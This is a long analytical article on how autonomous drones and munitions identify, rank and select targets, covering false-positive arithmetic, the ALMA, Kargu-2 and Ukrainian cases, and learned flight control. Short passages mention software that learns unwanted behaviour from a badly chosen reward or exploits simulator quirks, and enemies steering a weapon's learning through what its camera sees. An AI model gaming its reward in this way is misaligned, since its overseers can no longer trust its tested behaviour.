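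The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an American project of the 1990s and 2000s that never entered service, was designed to recognise military vehicles by their shape. The munition scanned the ground with a laser and used the measured distances to build up the three-dimensional shape of whatever was there. Its software then compared that shape with stored models of military vehicles.

A radar is a much easier target to define than a truck because it has to transmit to work, and engineers can describe its transmissions with a few measurements. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. The signal also shows that the radar is in use at that moment, for example to track aircraft. Harpy can't find a radar that is switched off, but this results in a missed target rather than an attack on the wrong one.

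A radar's signal carries no information about what is around the radar, so Harpy could hit a radar on top of a school, just as Horowitz's radar-homing missile could.

A truck's shape is weak evidence of whether it is a lawful target, because the same model can carry shells for an army or potatoes for a farmer. Even a tank's shape doesn't identify its owner, since Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72. Nor does it reliably show whether the tank still works, since a burnt-out tank can keep much of its shape. A program that matches shapes also has to recognise a tank with its turret turned or under a camouflage net, but allowing for more variation makes it match more other objects too.

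People are even harder to identify as lawful targets, because their status depends mostly on their role and conduct, which no fixed pattern captures. A fighter and a civilian may wear the same jacket, and a farmer carrying a long tool can look like a soldier with a rifle. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, but a sensor may register almost the same shape and body heat as a minute earlier.

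### Using a trained image classifier

In the newer design, developers train a program on labelled pictures until its labels mostly match theirs, rather than writing down the target's signature themselves. IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes classifiers trained on thousands of images to recognise categories such as "military truck", "person" or fuel storage tanks.

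A classifier of this kind needs only an ordinary camera, and it can recognise objects seen from odd angles or partly hidden, which a system that matches against a stored outline would miss. Armies can also use it against the targets that are hardest to define, including people, because it does not need a measured signature.

Nobody can read a classifier's rule, because it is spread over a very large number of parameters. If Harpy attacks the wrong transmitter, an engineer can look up which entry on its list the transmitter matched, but a classifier has no such list to check. The label "military truck" is only the name that developers gave to a set of pictures, and the program will apply it to anything that resembles those pictures in the features it has learned. These might include the shape of the cab, but also green paint or a muddy track.

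According to IBTimes Australia, developers argue that such drones can identify objects more precisely than a remote pilot can in battle. They may be better at spotting a vehicle in shaky, broken-up video, but better object recognition doesn't establish whose vehicle it is or what it is being used for.

### Why half the targets can be wrong

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when real targets are rare. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are on the roads of a district and 20 of them are military. A detector finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These figures are invented, but the rates would be good enough for a manufacturer to advertise. The detector would correctly flag 19 military vehicles and wrongly flag about 20 other vehicles, so about half of the vehicles it flagged would not be military.

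The detector finds 19 of the 20 military vehicles. It also flags 2% of the 980 civilian vehicles, or about 20. In total, it flags about 39 vehicles as targets, about half of them civilian.

In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, *d* is the share of those that the detector finds, and *f* is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, then

share of nominations that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

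Here that is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0196), or 49%.

An overall accuracy figure would hide the problem. This detector classifies about 979 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, so its maker could advertise 97.9% accuracy, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly.

The same detector gives very different results in different places:

- In an evacuated strip near the front with 20 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, it makes 19 correct nominations and on average 0.4 wrong ones. About 98% of its nominations are correct.
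- In the original district, about 49% are correct.
- If the 20 military vehicles left the district an hour ago, it still flags about 20 of the 980 civilian vehicles, and every nomination is wrong.

The last case matters most for a drone without a communications link. If the intelligence behind its mission is out of date, the drone will still find about 20 targets, and the scores may not show that all of them are false. Restricting a weapon to an area with few civilians can therefore improve its results more than a better detector would.

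Moving the threshold changes the mix. The figures in the next table are also invented and apply to the original district of 1,000 vehicles.

| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (finds 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | about 20 | about 0 | 98 | 83% |
| Medium (finds 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 19 | 1 | about 20 | 51% |
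| High (finds 80%, wrongly flags 0.2%) | 16 | 4 | about 2 | 11% |

With the high threshold, the detector misses four military vehicles and still gets about one nomination in nine wrong. Whether such errors are tolerable depends on whether someone checks the nominations before an attack. An analyst who checks every nomination could save a lot of work even at the medium setting, by looking at 39 vehicles instead of 1,000. But a weapon that attacked every nomination unchecked at that setting would attack more civilian vehicles than military ones.

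The same problem affects confidence scores. Suppose the developers tested their program on pictures of equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, and found that 90% of the vehicles with a certain score were military, or nine for every civilian one. In the district, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 49 to 1, so for every nine military vehicles with that score there are now 49 civilian ones. A vehicle with the same score from the same program now has only about a 16% chance of being military.

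A second look loses most of its potential benefit because the detector's errors on the two looks are rarely independent. A civilian lorry that resembles an army truck in one frame will probably resemble it in the next. If the errors were independent, the detector would flag a military vehicle both times in 90% of cases and a civilian one in only 0.04%, and about 98% of the nominations would be correct. A second look helps more if it comes from another angle or a different type of sensor.

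### Ranking the candidates

Ranking determines which of the nominated targets a weapon attacks, and it can raise or lower the risk of hitting a civilian vehicle. In the example, a drone that attacks the first vehicle above the threshold has about an even chance of hitting a civilian one. A drone that surveys the whole district first and attacks the vehicle with the highest score will often do better, if military vehicles tend to score higher than civilian ones.

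Most armies would also want the ranking to reflect military value, and this can push doubtful targets up the list. Suppose the formula multiplies value by confidence. A possible missile launcher with a value of 10 and a confidence of 0.4 gets 4 points, while an army truck with a value of 3 and a confidence of 0.95 gets 2.85. If the confidence threshold is low enough to include both, the drone attacks the possible launcher, which may well be something else, instead of the truck, which it has almost certainly identified correctly.

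A ranking only compares candidates with each other, so it has a top entry even when every candidate is wrong. The threshold and the profile therefore have to stop the attack when no candidate is good enough.

In the system that Scaleout describes, the drone can switch targets during the flight, without an operator, if one with a higher priority comes into view. Someone who watched it choose a vehicle and then lost the link could not be sure that it would attack that vehicle. If the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the chase once a detection passes a confidence threshold. A second vehicle of the same type near that spot might also pass the threshold.

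### The ALMA demonstration

In January 2026, at a demonstration in Sweden, a drone found an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive on it with nobody steering. The test was part of the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) project, which the weapons maker BAE Systems Bofors leads. Scaleout supplied the software. NATO's start-up accelerator gave Scaleout €100,000, training and access to test sites for a reconnaissance project with a different name, though some headlines linked the ALMA drone to NATO.

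Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the sequence from the company's video. After someone pressed a button to start, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, detected and located possible targets, ranked the engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and released the explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds, and the drone did all the processing on board.

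People had set the mission's parameters beforehand, and these called for an attack on an armoured engineering vehicle. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* describes that vehicle as the highest-value target the mission provided for. So the software found an object that matched the top entry on a list people had written, and didn't work out for itself that an engineering vehicle was worth more than the other things it saw. Amir's (2026) *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds in its headline that the drone relied on a human-drawn map, which suggests that people had also fixed where it would look.

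When people approve only a type of vehicle and the software picks the individual one, the software is still selecting the target. Official definitions can differ on such a case.

A pilot stood by and could have taken over, which would have required a working link to the drone, though Tom's Hardware notes that the mission itself didn't need communication. The test therefore supports the claim that the software could manage without the pilot. It is much weaker evidence of how a drone would perform under jamming, when it may also have lost satellite navigation and no pilot can take over.

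Scaleout, ALMA's developer, gives only a short account of it. Its *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* claims that the model told several types of target apart during search flights, and that onboard software selected targets based on the mission's requirements and live data about the surroundings. The company's longer article, from February, covers an Arctic test that Tom's Hardware treats as separate. The targets in the Arctic test were a missile-launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. None was an engineering vehicle, which is consistent with the tests being separate.

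The February article reports that heavy fog gave the detection models trouble, and Scaleout expects camouflage, Arctic surroundings or new kinds of target to make a fixed model worse over time. The article gives figures for how precisely the drone located its targets, but not for how often the software missed a target or flagged something that wasn't one. Without those two rates, nobody can do the calculation for the district of 1,000 vehicles.

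One staged success does not establish how often a weapon picks the right target. A weapon that is right only half the time still has an even chance of passing a single test. The organisers of a demonstration also choose what is on the range. If nearly everything there is a military vehicle, the software has hardly any chance to raise a false alarm, so the result is little guide to how it would perform on a road full of civilian traffic. ALMA does show that small onboard software can carry out the whole chain, from detection to release, at least once in a prepared setting. Tom's Hardware found no NATO order for the system and no use of it in combat.

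In another live-fire test that month, held in Florida, the software company Auterion had one operator strike three targets at the same time with a group of drones. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports that, according to the company, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation and guidance. By this account, unlike the Swedish software, Auterion's did not select an individual target. That difference is easy to miss in publicity such as the statement by Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, that "software now decides who brings mass to the fight".

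### Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya and concerns the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting a year earlier, when forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord drove the warlord Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli.

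ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the panel's statement that supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

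These few sentences made headlines two months later. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* was typical. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) quotes the researcher Zachary Kallenborn, who thought such an event would be "a new chapter in autonomous weapons". A news report in the AI Incident Database notes that the panel's 548-page document describes the attack only briefly, and that the United Nations declined to comment.

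The passage doesn't establish whether a Kargu-2 ever chose a target by itself. The word "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted aircraft could have carried out any of the attacks. "Remotely engaged" sounds, if anything, like a person attacking from a distance. "Programmed to attack" describes what a weapon could do, and the Kargu-2 can also be flown manually, according to an article from The Verge in the ICRC casebook. The panel may have had more evidence than it published.

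The panel's report doesn't establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. It said that Haftar's retreating forces suffered "significant casualties" under continual harassment from both uncrewed aircraft and autonomous weapons, but didn't say how many each caused. Axios read this as implying that the autonomous weapons had probably killed soldiers. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) stresses that the panel never specified whether anyone died. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, refers only to "a possible use" of such weapons.

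STM rejected the panel's description, according to the Shephard Media headline *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. But the company's own marketing had described the Kargu as using machine learning to classify objects and so "select and engage targets", according to The Independent.

The two statements can be reconciled. A 2020 STM promotional film shows an operator picking the target and the drone only making the final dive. If "select" in the marketing meant only that, the Kargu-2 could lock on to a target the operator had picked, and the panel overstated its abilities. But a manufacturer has reason to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and to deny it when the United Nations asks questions, so neither statement is strong evidence alone. The Libyan case is reasonable evidence that a weapon with an advertised autonomous mode was at the battle, but poor evidence that the weapon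 chose whom to attack.

### What has come to light since

The evidence from Ukraine is better. In July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. IBTimes Australia reports that, according to investigators, people sent the drone towards the station and its software then picked the exact target, most likely some propane tanks.

Two findings from wreckage support this. The recovered drones had onboard computers but no communication antennas, so nobody could have steered them in the last seconds. Katola also reports that the object-recognition software was unencrypted, so investigators could read the code that defined its targets. In Libya, by contrast, the public had only the panel's description.

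A missing antenna rules out a pilot, but the drone could still have flown to coordinates someone had typed in. Readable code shows what the software could recognise, but investigators have to infer that it recognised the propane tanks on that flight. It is unclear how much the people who launched the drone had already decided. If they sent it to that petrol station to blow up the tanks, they chose the place and the kind of object, and the software chose little more than the point of impact, whereas it chose far more if they sent it to search a district. The findings also come largely from Ukrainian officers, who are one side in the war.

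Ukraine has described other Russian drones of this kind. Its military intelligence service says one, which it calls V2U, can fly and select targets autonomously. Air-defence units intercepted another autonomous type, the MS001, in the Sumy region.

Western armies describe their trials in ambiguous language. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026) reports on an exercise on Salisbury Plain in England, where Australian, American and British soldiers programmed swarms of drones that flew while "autonomously picking out targets among woodlands". "Picking out" could mean drawing a soldier's attention to a vehicle or deciding to attack it.

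When a drone dives on a truck, an outsider can rarely tell whether a pilot steered it all the way, an operator marked the truck before the link failed, or software found the truck by itself. The visible part of the attack looks the same in all three cases. The same model of drone can often work in any of these ways, depending on a setting, so identifying the model from a photograph doesn't show which one was used. Video from the drone might help, but the army that flew it decides which clips to release.

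To find out what a human did, an investigator would need the target profile and threshold for that mission, the software version, a record of when the drone was connected to its operator, and a log of what the operator saw and pressed. The explosion may destroy any of these records stored on the drone. The army that launched it holds the rest, and will rarely want to reveal to an enemy how its weapons choose targets, or to a court that no human chose the target in question.

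## What learning would mean in a flying weapon

Air-defence planners also expect future drones and munitions to learn. A trained model is a procedure plus a large set of numbers, its parameters. Engineers write it as *f*(*x*; θ), where *x* is the input, such as a camera frame, and θ stands for all the parameters. Learning means changing θ. People use "learning" for four arrangements, which differ mainly in when θ changes and whether anybody can test the result before the weapon uses it.

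| Arrangement | Data that goes in | What changes | Who can check the change | Public evidence in fielded weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training before deployment | Labelled pictures or simulated flights | All the parameters, until developers freeze the model | The developer and the army's testers | Good |
| Retraining between missions | Recordings of earlier flights | The next version of the model | The same people, if they have time | Plausible, poorly documented |
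| Sharing updates across a fleet | Recordings or parameter changes from many drones | The model on every drone | Whoever runs the central computer | Thin |
| Online learning in flight | Whatever the sensors pick up on that flight | The parameters of one drone, in mid-mission | Nobody, until the drone lands or reports back | No well-documented case |

The image classifiers in drones flying over Ukraine were trained before deployment. Training before deployment is also enough for the weapons that armies now buy in bulk. The Pentagon has ordered 14,000 drones from the California start-up Neros, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). Neros advertises that its winning drone flies itself to a target an operator has selected, which a machine-learning model can do without changing after training.

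Retraining and fleet updates are hard for outsiders to detect. Even when outsiders know that a manufacturer has sent new software to its drones, the update may contain a model retrained on last month's video, or it may only fix a fault in the battery display.

### Learning from labelled pictures

Most recognition software comes from supervised learning, the training on labelled pictures that produces image classifiers. For each picture, the model guesses the label, a formula measures how wrong the guess was, and the training program nudges the parameters to make the error a little smaller:

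new θ = old θ − (step size) × (direction in which the error grows fastest)

Suppose the model scores a picture of a truck 0.3 for "truck". After one small adjustment, the score might be 0.31. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection of pictures.

The method needs somebody who knows the right answer. A person can easily label a picture of a truck, but no instructor can write down the correct stick position for every fiftieth of a second of a dogfight.

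### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning gets round this by scoring results. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe it as learning by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They were runners-up in a simulated air-combat contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The loop runs like this:

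1. At step *t* the software receives the state *s*<sub>t</sub>, for example the aircraft's position and speed.
2. Its policy π, the rule it is learning, picks an action *a*<sub>t</sub>.
3. The simulator works out the next state and returns a reward *r*<sub>t</sub>.
4. The training program adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

The aim is to make the expected total as large as possible:

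*R* = *r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 7.29. Because later rewards still count, a racing drone can learn to brake before a sharp turn, losing some time now so that it can pass the gates that follow.

The software has to try some actions that look worse in order to find better ones. Real aircraft are too expensive for this trial and error. Guido de Croon, who helped build a champion racing drone at Delft University of Technology, says in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the software needs "millions of tries". His team therefore trained its flying software in simulation.

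Even in a simulator, rewards may come too rarely for software to learn from them. In the dogfight contest, the software scored only when its aircraft was close to the opponent and pointed almost straight at it. Untrained software flying at random may never manage this. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards along the way, based on what experts know about air combat. This meant that people still supplied a good deal of the tactical knowledge. It also carries a risk, because software can learn behaviour that nobody wanted if a reward is badly chosen.

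### AlphaDogfight

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which ended in August 2020, eight teams competed with software that flew a simulated F-16. They had spent less than a year preparing it, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other teams and then won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. The runner-up, Lockheed Martin, also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

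The fights were one against one and used only guns, and the simulation didn't model individual bullets. In the version that Pope and colleagues describe, an aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow cone ahead of its opponent's nose, 500 to 3,000 feet away. It lost health faster at closer range. An aircraft also lost the fight if it dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

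Heron's software had several advantages that it would not have in a war. Aviation Today (2020) reports that the software had perfect information about both aircraft, so it did not have to find the enemy with radar or guess where he had gone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, it also ignored the safety rules that American pilots train under, such as keeping at least 500 feet from the other aircraft. It did stay within the g-forces that a real F-16 can take.

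Banger started out following the rules, then tried to work out how the software fought. He survived longer in each round, though he never hit it. Still, the human was the one who learned during the contest, and he did so from five examples.

The trials left out nearly everything that makes a decision to shoot difficult. The only other aircraft was an enemy, so the software never had to identify a target or distinguish it from an airliner. The opponent couldn't hide or pretend to be somewhere else. The programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, was also sceptical about simulation. "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed," he said, according to The Next Web (2020), which adds that the software might have been exploiting some digital quirk.

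### Why simulation and real flight differ

A simulator is a set of equations, and some of the numbers in them are always slightly wrong. Real motors wear, the air behind a fast drone is turbulent, and cameras shake. A policy trained over millions of simulated attempts will have learned whatever works in the equations, including behaviour that works only because of their errors.

The usual remedy is to train the policy on many slightly different simulated aircraft, some heavier, some with weaker motors, so that it can't rely on the exact characteristics of any one. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) used this method for the Delft racing drone and compared the simulated results with real flights. Simulated finishing times were close to the real ones, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not properly model the drone's errors in estimating its position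 from camera images.

That result is awkward for weapons, because a simulator can predict quite well how a system performs when it works and still predict badly how often it fails. *On Your Own* (2025), another paper on racing drones against human pilots, lists transfer from simulation to reality as an open research question.

### From the simulator to real fighters

In December 2022, developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded the dogfighting software into the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). In 2023 the programme began testing the X-62A in close-range dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports these flights but does not give a score.

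In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in an F-16 while software flew it at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight is good evidence that senior officials trusted the aircraft, but it is little evidence of how the software would perform in a fight.

The aerodynamics in these tests were real, but the software's information about its opponent was still almost as complete as it would be in a simulator. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran the follow-on programme until July 2026, told Aerospace America that the software on the X-62A had "perfect" information and used simulations instead of live sensors.

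The follow-on, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is aimed at combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range, first with crewed F-16s and later with an uncrewed combat aircraft, according to DARPA's *AIR*. The agency has put more than $132 million into it. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that software had flown an F-16, one of a group of ordinary jets fitted with an autonomy kit. A test pilot took off, handed control to the software with a switch, and took it back to land.

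Software on these jets has to rely on the same sensors as every other F-16. The plan is to start with dogfights, then move to one-against-one combat at increasing distances, then two against two, and then four against four. Valpiani said a new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four against four. The programme will add electronic warfare at some point. Valpiani also said the flights will explore how well the software copes with "uncertainty, deception and degradation", so the programme did not yet have results on these as of July 2026.

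Valpiani also claimed that all earlier work of this kind had used a simulated stand-in. One set of flights on the X-62A doesn't fit that claim. Lockheed Martin, which supplied the software, reported in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) that the aircraft's software intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights in April 2026, using live data from an infrared sensor. An intercept here meant flying into a good position behind or near the T-38. The software did not have to decide whether the T-38 was hostile, and everyone involved knew that it wasn't.

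Stickney's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* reports that software trained in large simulations also flew the X-62A in missile-evasion tests in February. In April, the test pilot school used the same aircraft to try out safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits its users have set, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. It makes sense to pair such rules with a learned policy, because people can read and test the rules separately. The rules work best for limits that are easy to measure, such as height or a boundary on a map, and "don't attack civilians" is not that kind of limit.

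### Racing against human champions

Drone racing is a cleaner test of flying skill because everyone flies the same track and is timed. In June 2022 a policy trained by reinforcement learning beat three human champions in Zurich, each of whom had practised on the track for a week. But a motion-capture system in the arena gave the drone near-perfect data on its own position, as *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) acknowledges, and the drone reacted with less delay than the pilots.

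Autonomous drones raced without that help at a contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and its own motion sensors, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates in a hall. The Delft system, MonoRace, won the knockout tournament against human pilots, beating three world champions. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, and it reached about 100 km/h.

The heats give no direct comparison of finishing times between MonoRace and its three human opponents. The results that Bahnam and colleagues publish show no finishing time for any of those humans, and none for MonoRace in the final. The drone was faster, since humans in other heats recorded times such as 19.14 and 19.71 seconds. It was also unreliable. The version that won the time trial for autonomous drones completed five of its seven flights, while a slower and more cautious version completed 88% of 43.

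MonoRace's software knew the course in advance. The paper describes a map of the gates, which the drone compared with its camera images, although Live Science writes that it had no preloaded map. The vision software also depended on the gates being rectangular, whereas a human pilot can adapt to a new shape without practice. In a separate race with four autonomous drones, MonoRace flew into another team's drone because it could not detect other drones, and came third.

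Humans won the rematch in January 2026. MinChan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, and a drone from the Abu Dhabi team TII Racing had won four races each when the drone hit a gate in the ninth and couldn't recover, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organisers. TII Racing's drone had set the championship's fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds.

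Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, attributed the difference to Kim's ability to carry on after a crash, which her drone lacked. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports her adding that lighting the drone had not trained on could affect its camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors until it lost control. In a race between four autonomous drones the same day, two hit gates almost at once, a third spun off course and one finished.

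Software small enough to run onboard a drone can now fly a known racing course about as well as the best human pilots, and sometimes better. This supports the claim that a munition could steer hard and fast with no link to an operator. Racing results are not evidence that it could choose targets, because every gate on the course is legitimate, there are no bystanders, and nobody moves the gates to fool the drone.

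### When conditions change

The lighting problem in Abu Dhabi is a small example of a general weakness. A model learns the patterns in its training data, and it stays accurate only while the new data it receives is similar.

In an invented example, a classifier gets 95% of pictures without snow right and 60% of pictures with snow. If 5% of the test pictures have snow, the developer measures an accuracy of 93%. In January, 80% of the drone's pictures have snow, and accuracy falls to 67%. The parameters have not changed, and the software may report the same high confidence because it also computes its confidence from those parameters.

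New terrain can do the same. A model trained on ploughed fields has learned little that helps it in a town, where vehicles stand half hidden behind walls and next to objects that were not in its training data. A change in the enemy's practice is worse because, unlike snow, it is a deliberate response to the weapon. An army that notices which of its vehicles get hit will change how it paints, parks and covers them. The model then performs worse, and earlier test results no longer measure how well it works against that army.

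The argument for a weapon that learns in flight is that it could adjust to snow or a new camouflage pattern without waiting for its developers. A frozen model also has the same blind spots on every drone that carries it, so an enemy who finds one can exploit it against the whole fleet.

### Why armies would not want a weapon to learn in flight

The first obstacle to learning is a lack of feedback. A racing drone in a simulator gets a result within seconds of trying to pass a gate, and it can try again a million times. A loitering munition attacks once, and the explosion destroys the computer that could have learned from the attack. A reusable drone can make more attempts, but at 20 missions a day it would need 137 years to make a million.

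Most of those attempts would not show whether the software chose correctly, because a burning truck looks much the same whether it carried shells or potatoes. The software could use its own answers as training labels, but this can make it less accurate. In the earlier example of a district with 1,000 vehicles, the detector flagged about 39 as military, and roughly half of them were civilian. If it then trained on those 39, roughly half of its new examples of military vehicles would be civilian, and it would assign higher confidence to the same mistakes.

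The people a weapon is targeting also control much of what its camera sees over a battlefield, whereas the developer chooses the training pictures in a laboratory. If the weapon learns from what its camera records, those people have some influence over how it later behaves, and the operator, who may have no link to the weapon, can't see this happening.

An army would also lose track of what it had approved. Testers examine a model with parameters θ₀ and allow it into service, but after an hour of online learning the drone is flying with different parameters, which nobody has tested. If 100 identical drones learn separately, they will have 100 different models by the end of the day, and a test of one is weak evidence about the other 99. Lundgren and Wood argued that a weapon that rewrites itself in the field almost certainly can't pass the testing the law requires. Even apart from the law,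 a commander can't plan an attack around a weapon whose behaviour may have changed since that morning.

Training takes more computing than running a finished model does, and small drones are already short of it.

These objections are much weaker for flying than for targeting. When a drone has a chipped propeller, its sensors measure hundreds of times a second whether it moved the way it steered. An enemy has little control over this feedback, and a mistake makes the drone wobble or crash. Target lock is somewhere in between. It updates its stored picture of a truck in every frame, and some tracking programs also adjust a small set of parameters. Strictly speaking, that is online learning, but it concerns a single truck for perhaps a minute, and the software then discards the result.

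When planners warn of munitions that learn, the danger therefore depends heavily on which part of the munition they mean. Online adjustment of flight control is plausible and fairly harmless. A weapon that revises its criteria for identifying targets during an attack would be a poor purchase and far more dangerous.

### The case for rapid retraining

An army can get most of the benefit of learning by keeping the model fixed in flight and updating it often on the ground. Drones record what they see. People check and label the recordings, developers train a new version, and testers compare it with the old one. If the new version is better, the army installs it across the fleet. If it later turns out badly, the army can go back to the old one.

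Bahnam and colleagues did a small version of this in Abu Dhabi. Crashes and repairs kept shifting the angle of the drone's camera, so the team would fly a lap with one of its safer models and use the images to correct the software's estimate of the angle before racing again. They also trained their fastest model from an earlier one. The angle correction needed no human labels because the team knew the shape and size of the gates, and could compare where the software expected them in the images with where they appeared. This comparison was an imperfect guide to the camera angle, because other errors, such as those in the software's model of how the drone flies, also shift the expected position. Nobody has even an imperfect reference of this kind for checking a weapon's judgment about who owns a truck.

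Pooling recordings from many drones makes rare events easier to notice. Suppose a new kind of camouflage turns up on one flight in 100. A single drone that flies ten missions has about a 10% chance of encountering it. A fleet that flies 1,000 missions in a week will encounter it about ten times, which is enough for a person to notice a pattern and look for more pictures.

Drones could also train separately and send home only their parameter changes, which may take less radio time than video. But people would then not see the training data. An analyst who would throw out a picture of a tractor labeled "missile launcher" can't spot the same mistake in a list of a million small changes to numbers. Sharing also means that one bad update reaches every drone.

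The enemy can still influence the data when a weapon's model is retrained on the ground, but people have a chance to catch it. Ground retraining also reduces the feedback problem, because a second drone or a satellite can photograph the wreck the next day, though somebody still has to examine and label the images.

A one-way drone has to transmit its video before it explodes, so the recordings will include many flights with a good link but few of the jammed final seconds, when the software matters most. Fibre-optic drones may help fill this gap, because their cable can carry a clear picture until impact.

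GovAI recommends that the Pentagon set up programmes to collect and share high-quality data for training autonomy models. It also notes that drone developers can't retrain the most capable commercial models on military data, because the leading American companies keep their models' parameters private. Developers can retrain models whose parameters are public, but the best of those come from China.

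A related strand of AIR seeks models that account for uncertainty and improve automatically as data accumulate, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Will drones on missions be able to autonomously decide* (2025). This is a second-hand description of a research goal, and an army could meet that goal with all the learning done on the ground.

The main weakness of retraining is that it is slow, because each new model has to be tested again. Training on snow, for example, can make a model worse on mud. Lockheed Martin presents it as an achievement that integrating and ground testing its software on the X-62A took only three months. A cheap drone with no pilot aboard shouldn't need that long, but if the enemy changes its camouflage every two weeks and a proper test takes four, the army has to choose between an outdated model and one that hasn't been properly tested. Soldiers who are losing drones every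 day will press for the newer model. They may be right that it would save drones, but the people on the road below have no say in how much testing is skipped.

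## How software chooses the best course of action

When software selects "the best solution", it picks the option that scores highest under a formula people wrote. A different formula can make a different option best, even if the drone, its sensors and the road below stay the same.

The standard form comes from decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected value:

choose the action *a* that makes Σ<sub>s</sub> *P*(*s* | *o*) × *U*(*a*, *s*) as large as possible, subject to the constraints

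For each possible action, the software multiplies the probability of each state the world might be in by the value of taking that action in that state, then adds up the results. This sum is the objective function, the score that the software maximizes.

| Term | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | An action, such as attacking a certain truck or flying home | A list that designers wrote |
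| *s* | A possible state of the world, such as "this truck belongs to the army" | Another list, which omits whatever the designers didn't think of |
| *o* | The sensor readings | Measurement, with errors |
| *P*(*s* \| *o*) | The probability of that state, given the readings | A guess, often based on a classifier's confidence score |
| *U*(*a*, *s*) | How good or bad the action is if that state is the true one | A value judgment, plus a guess about military effects |
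| Constraints | Rules that remove an action whatever its score | People, before launch |

The multiplication and addition are exact, but the probabilities and some of the values are guesses, so the answer can be no better than those guesses.

Some weapons use a cruder score, such as a simple priority list, instead of calculating the whole sum. The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes advanced anti-ship missiles that can look for several types of target and choose one according to parameters that people set before launch.

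### Two possible targets and the option to abort

Suppose a drone with no link to its operator has three options. It can attack target A, which is worth 10 points and has a 70% chance of being what it appears to be. It can attack target B, which is worth 6 points and has a 95% chance of being what it appears to be. Or it can abort, which is worth 0. For simplicity, assume every attack hits.

If *p* is the chance of a correct identification, *v* is the value of the target and *L* is the penalty for hitting a wrong one, then

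expected value of attacking = *pv* − (1 − *p*)*L*

| Penalty for a wrong target | Attack A | Attack B | Abort | The software picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5.7 | 0 | A |
| 20 | 1 | 4.7 | 0 | B |
| 200 | −53 | −4.3 | 0 | Abort |

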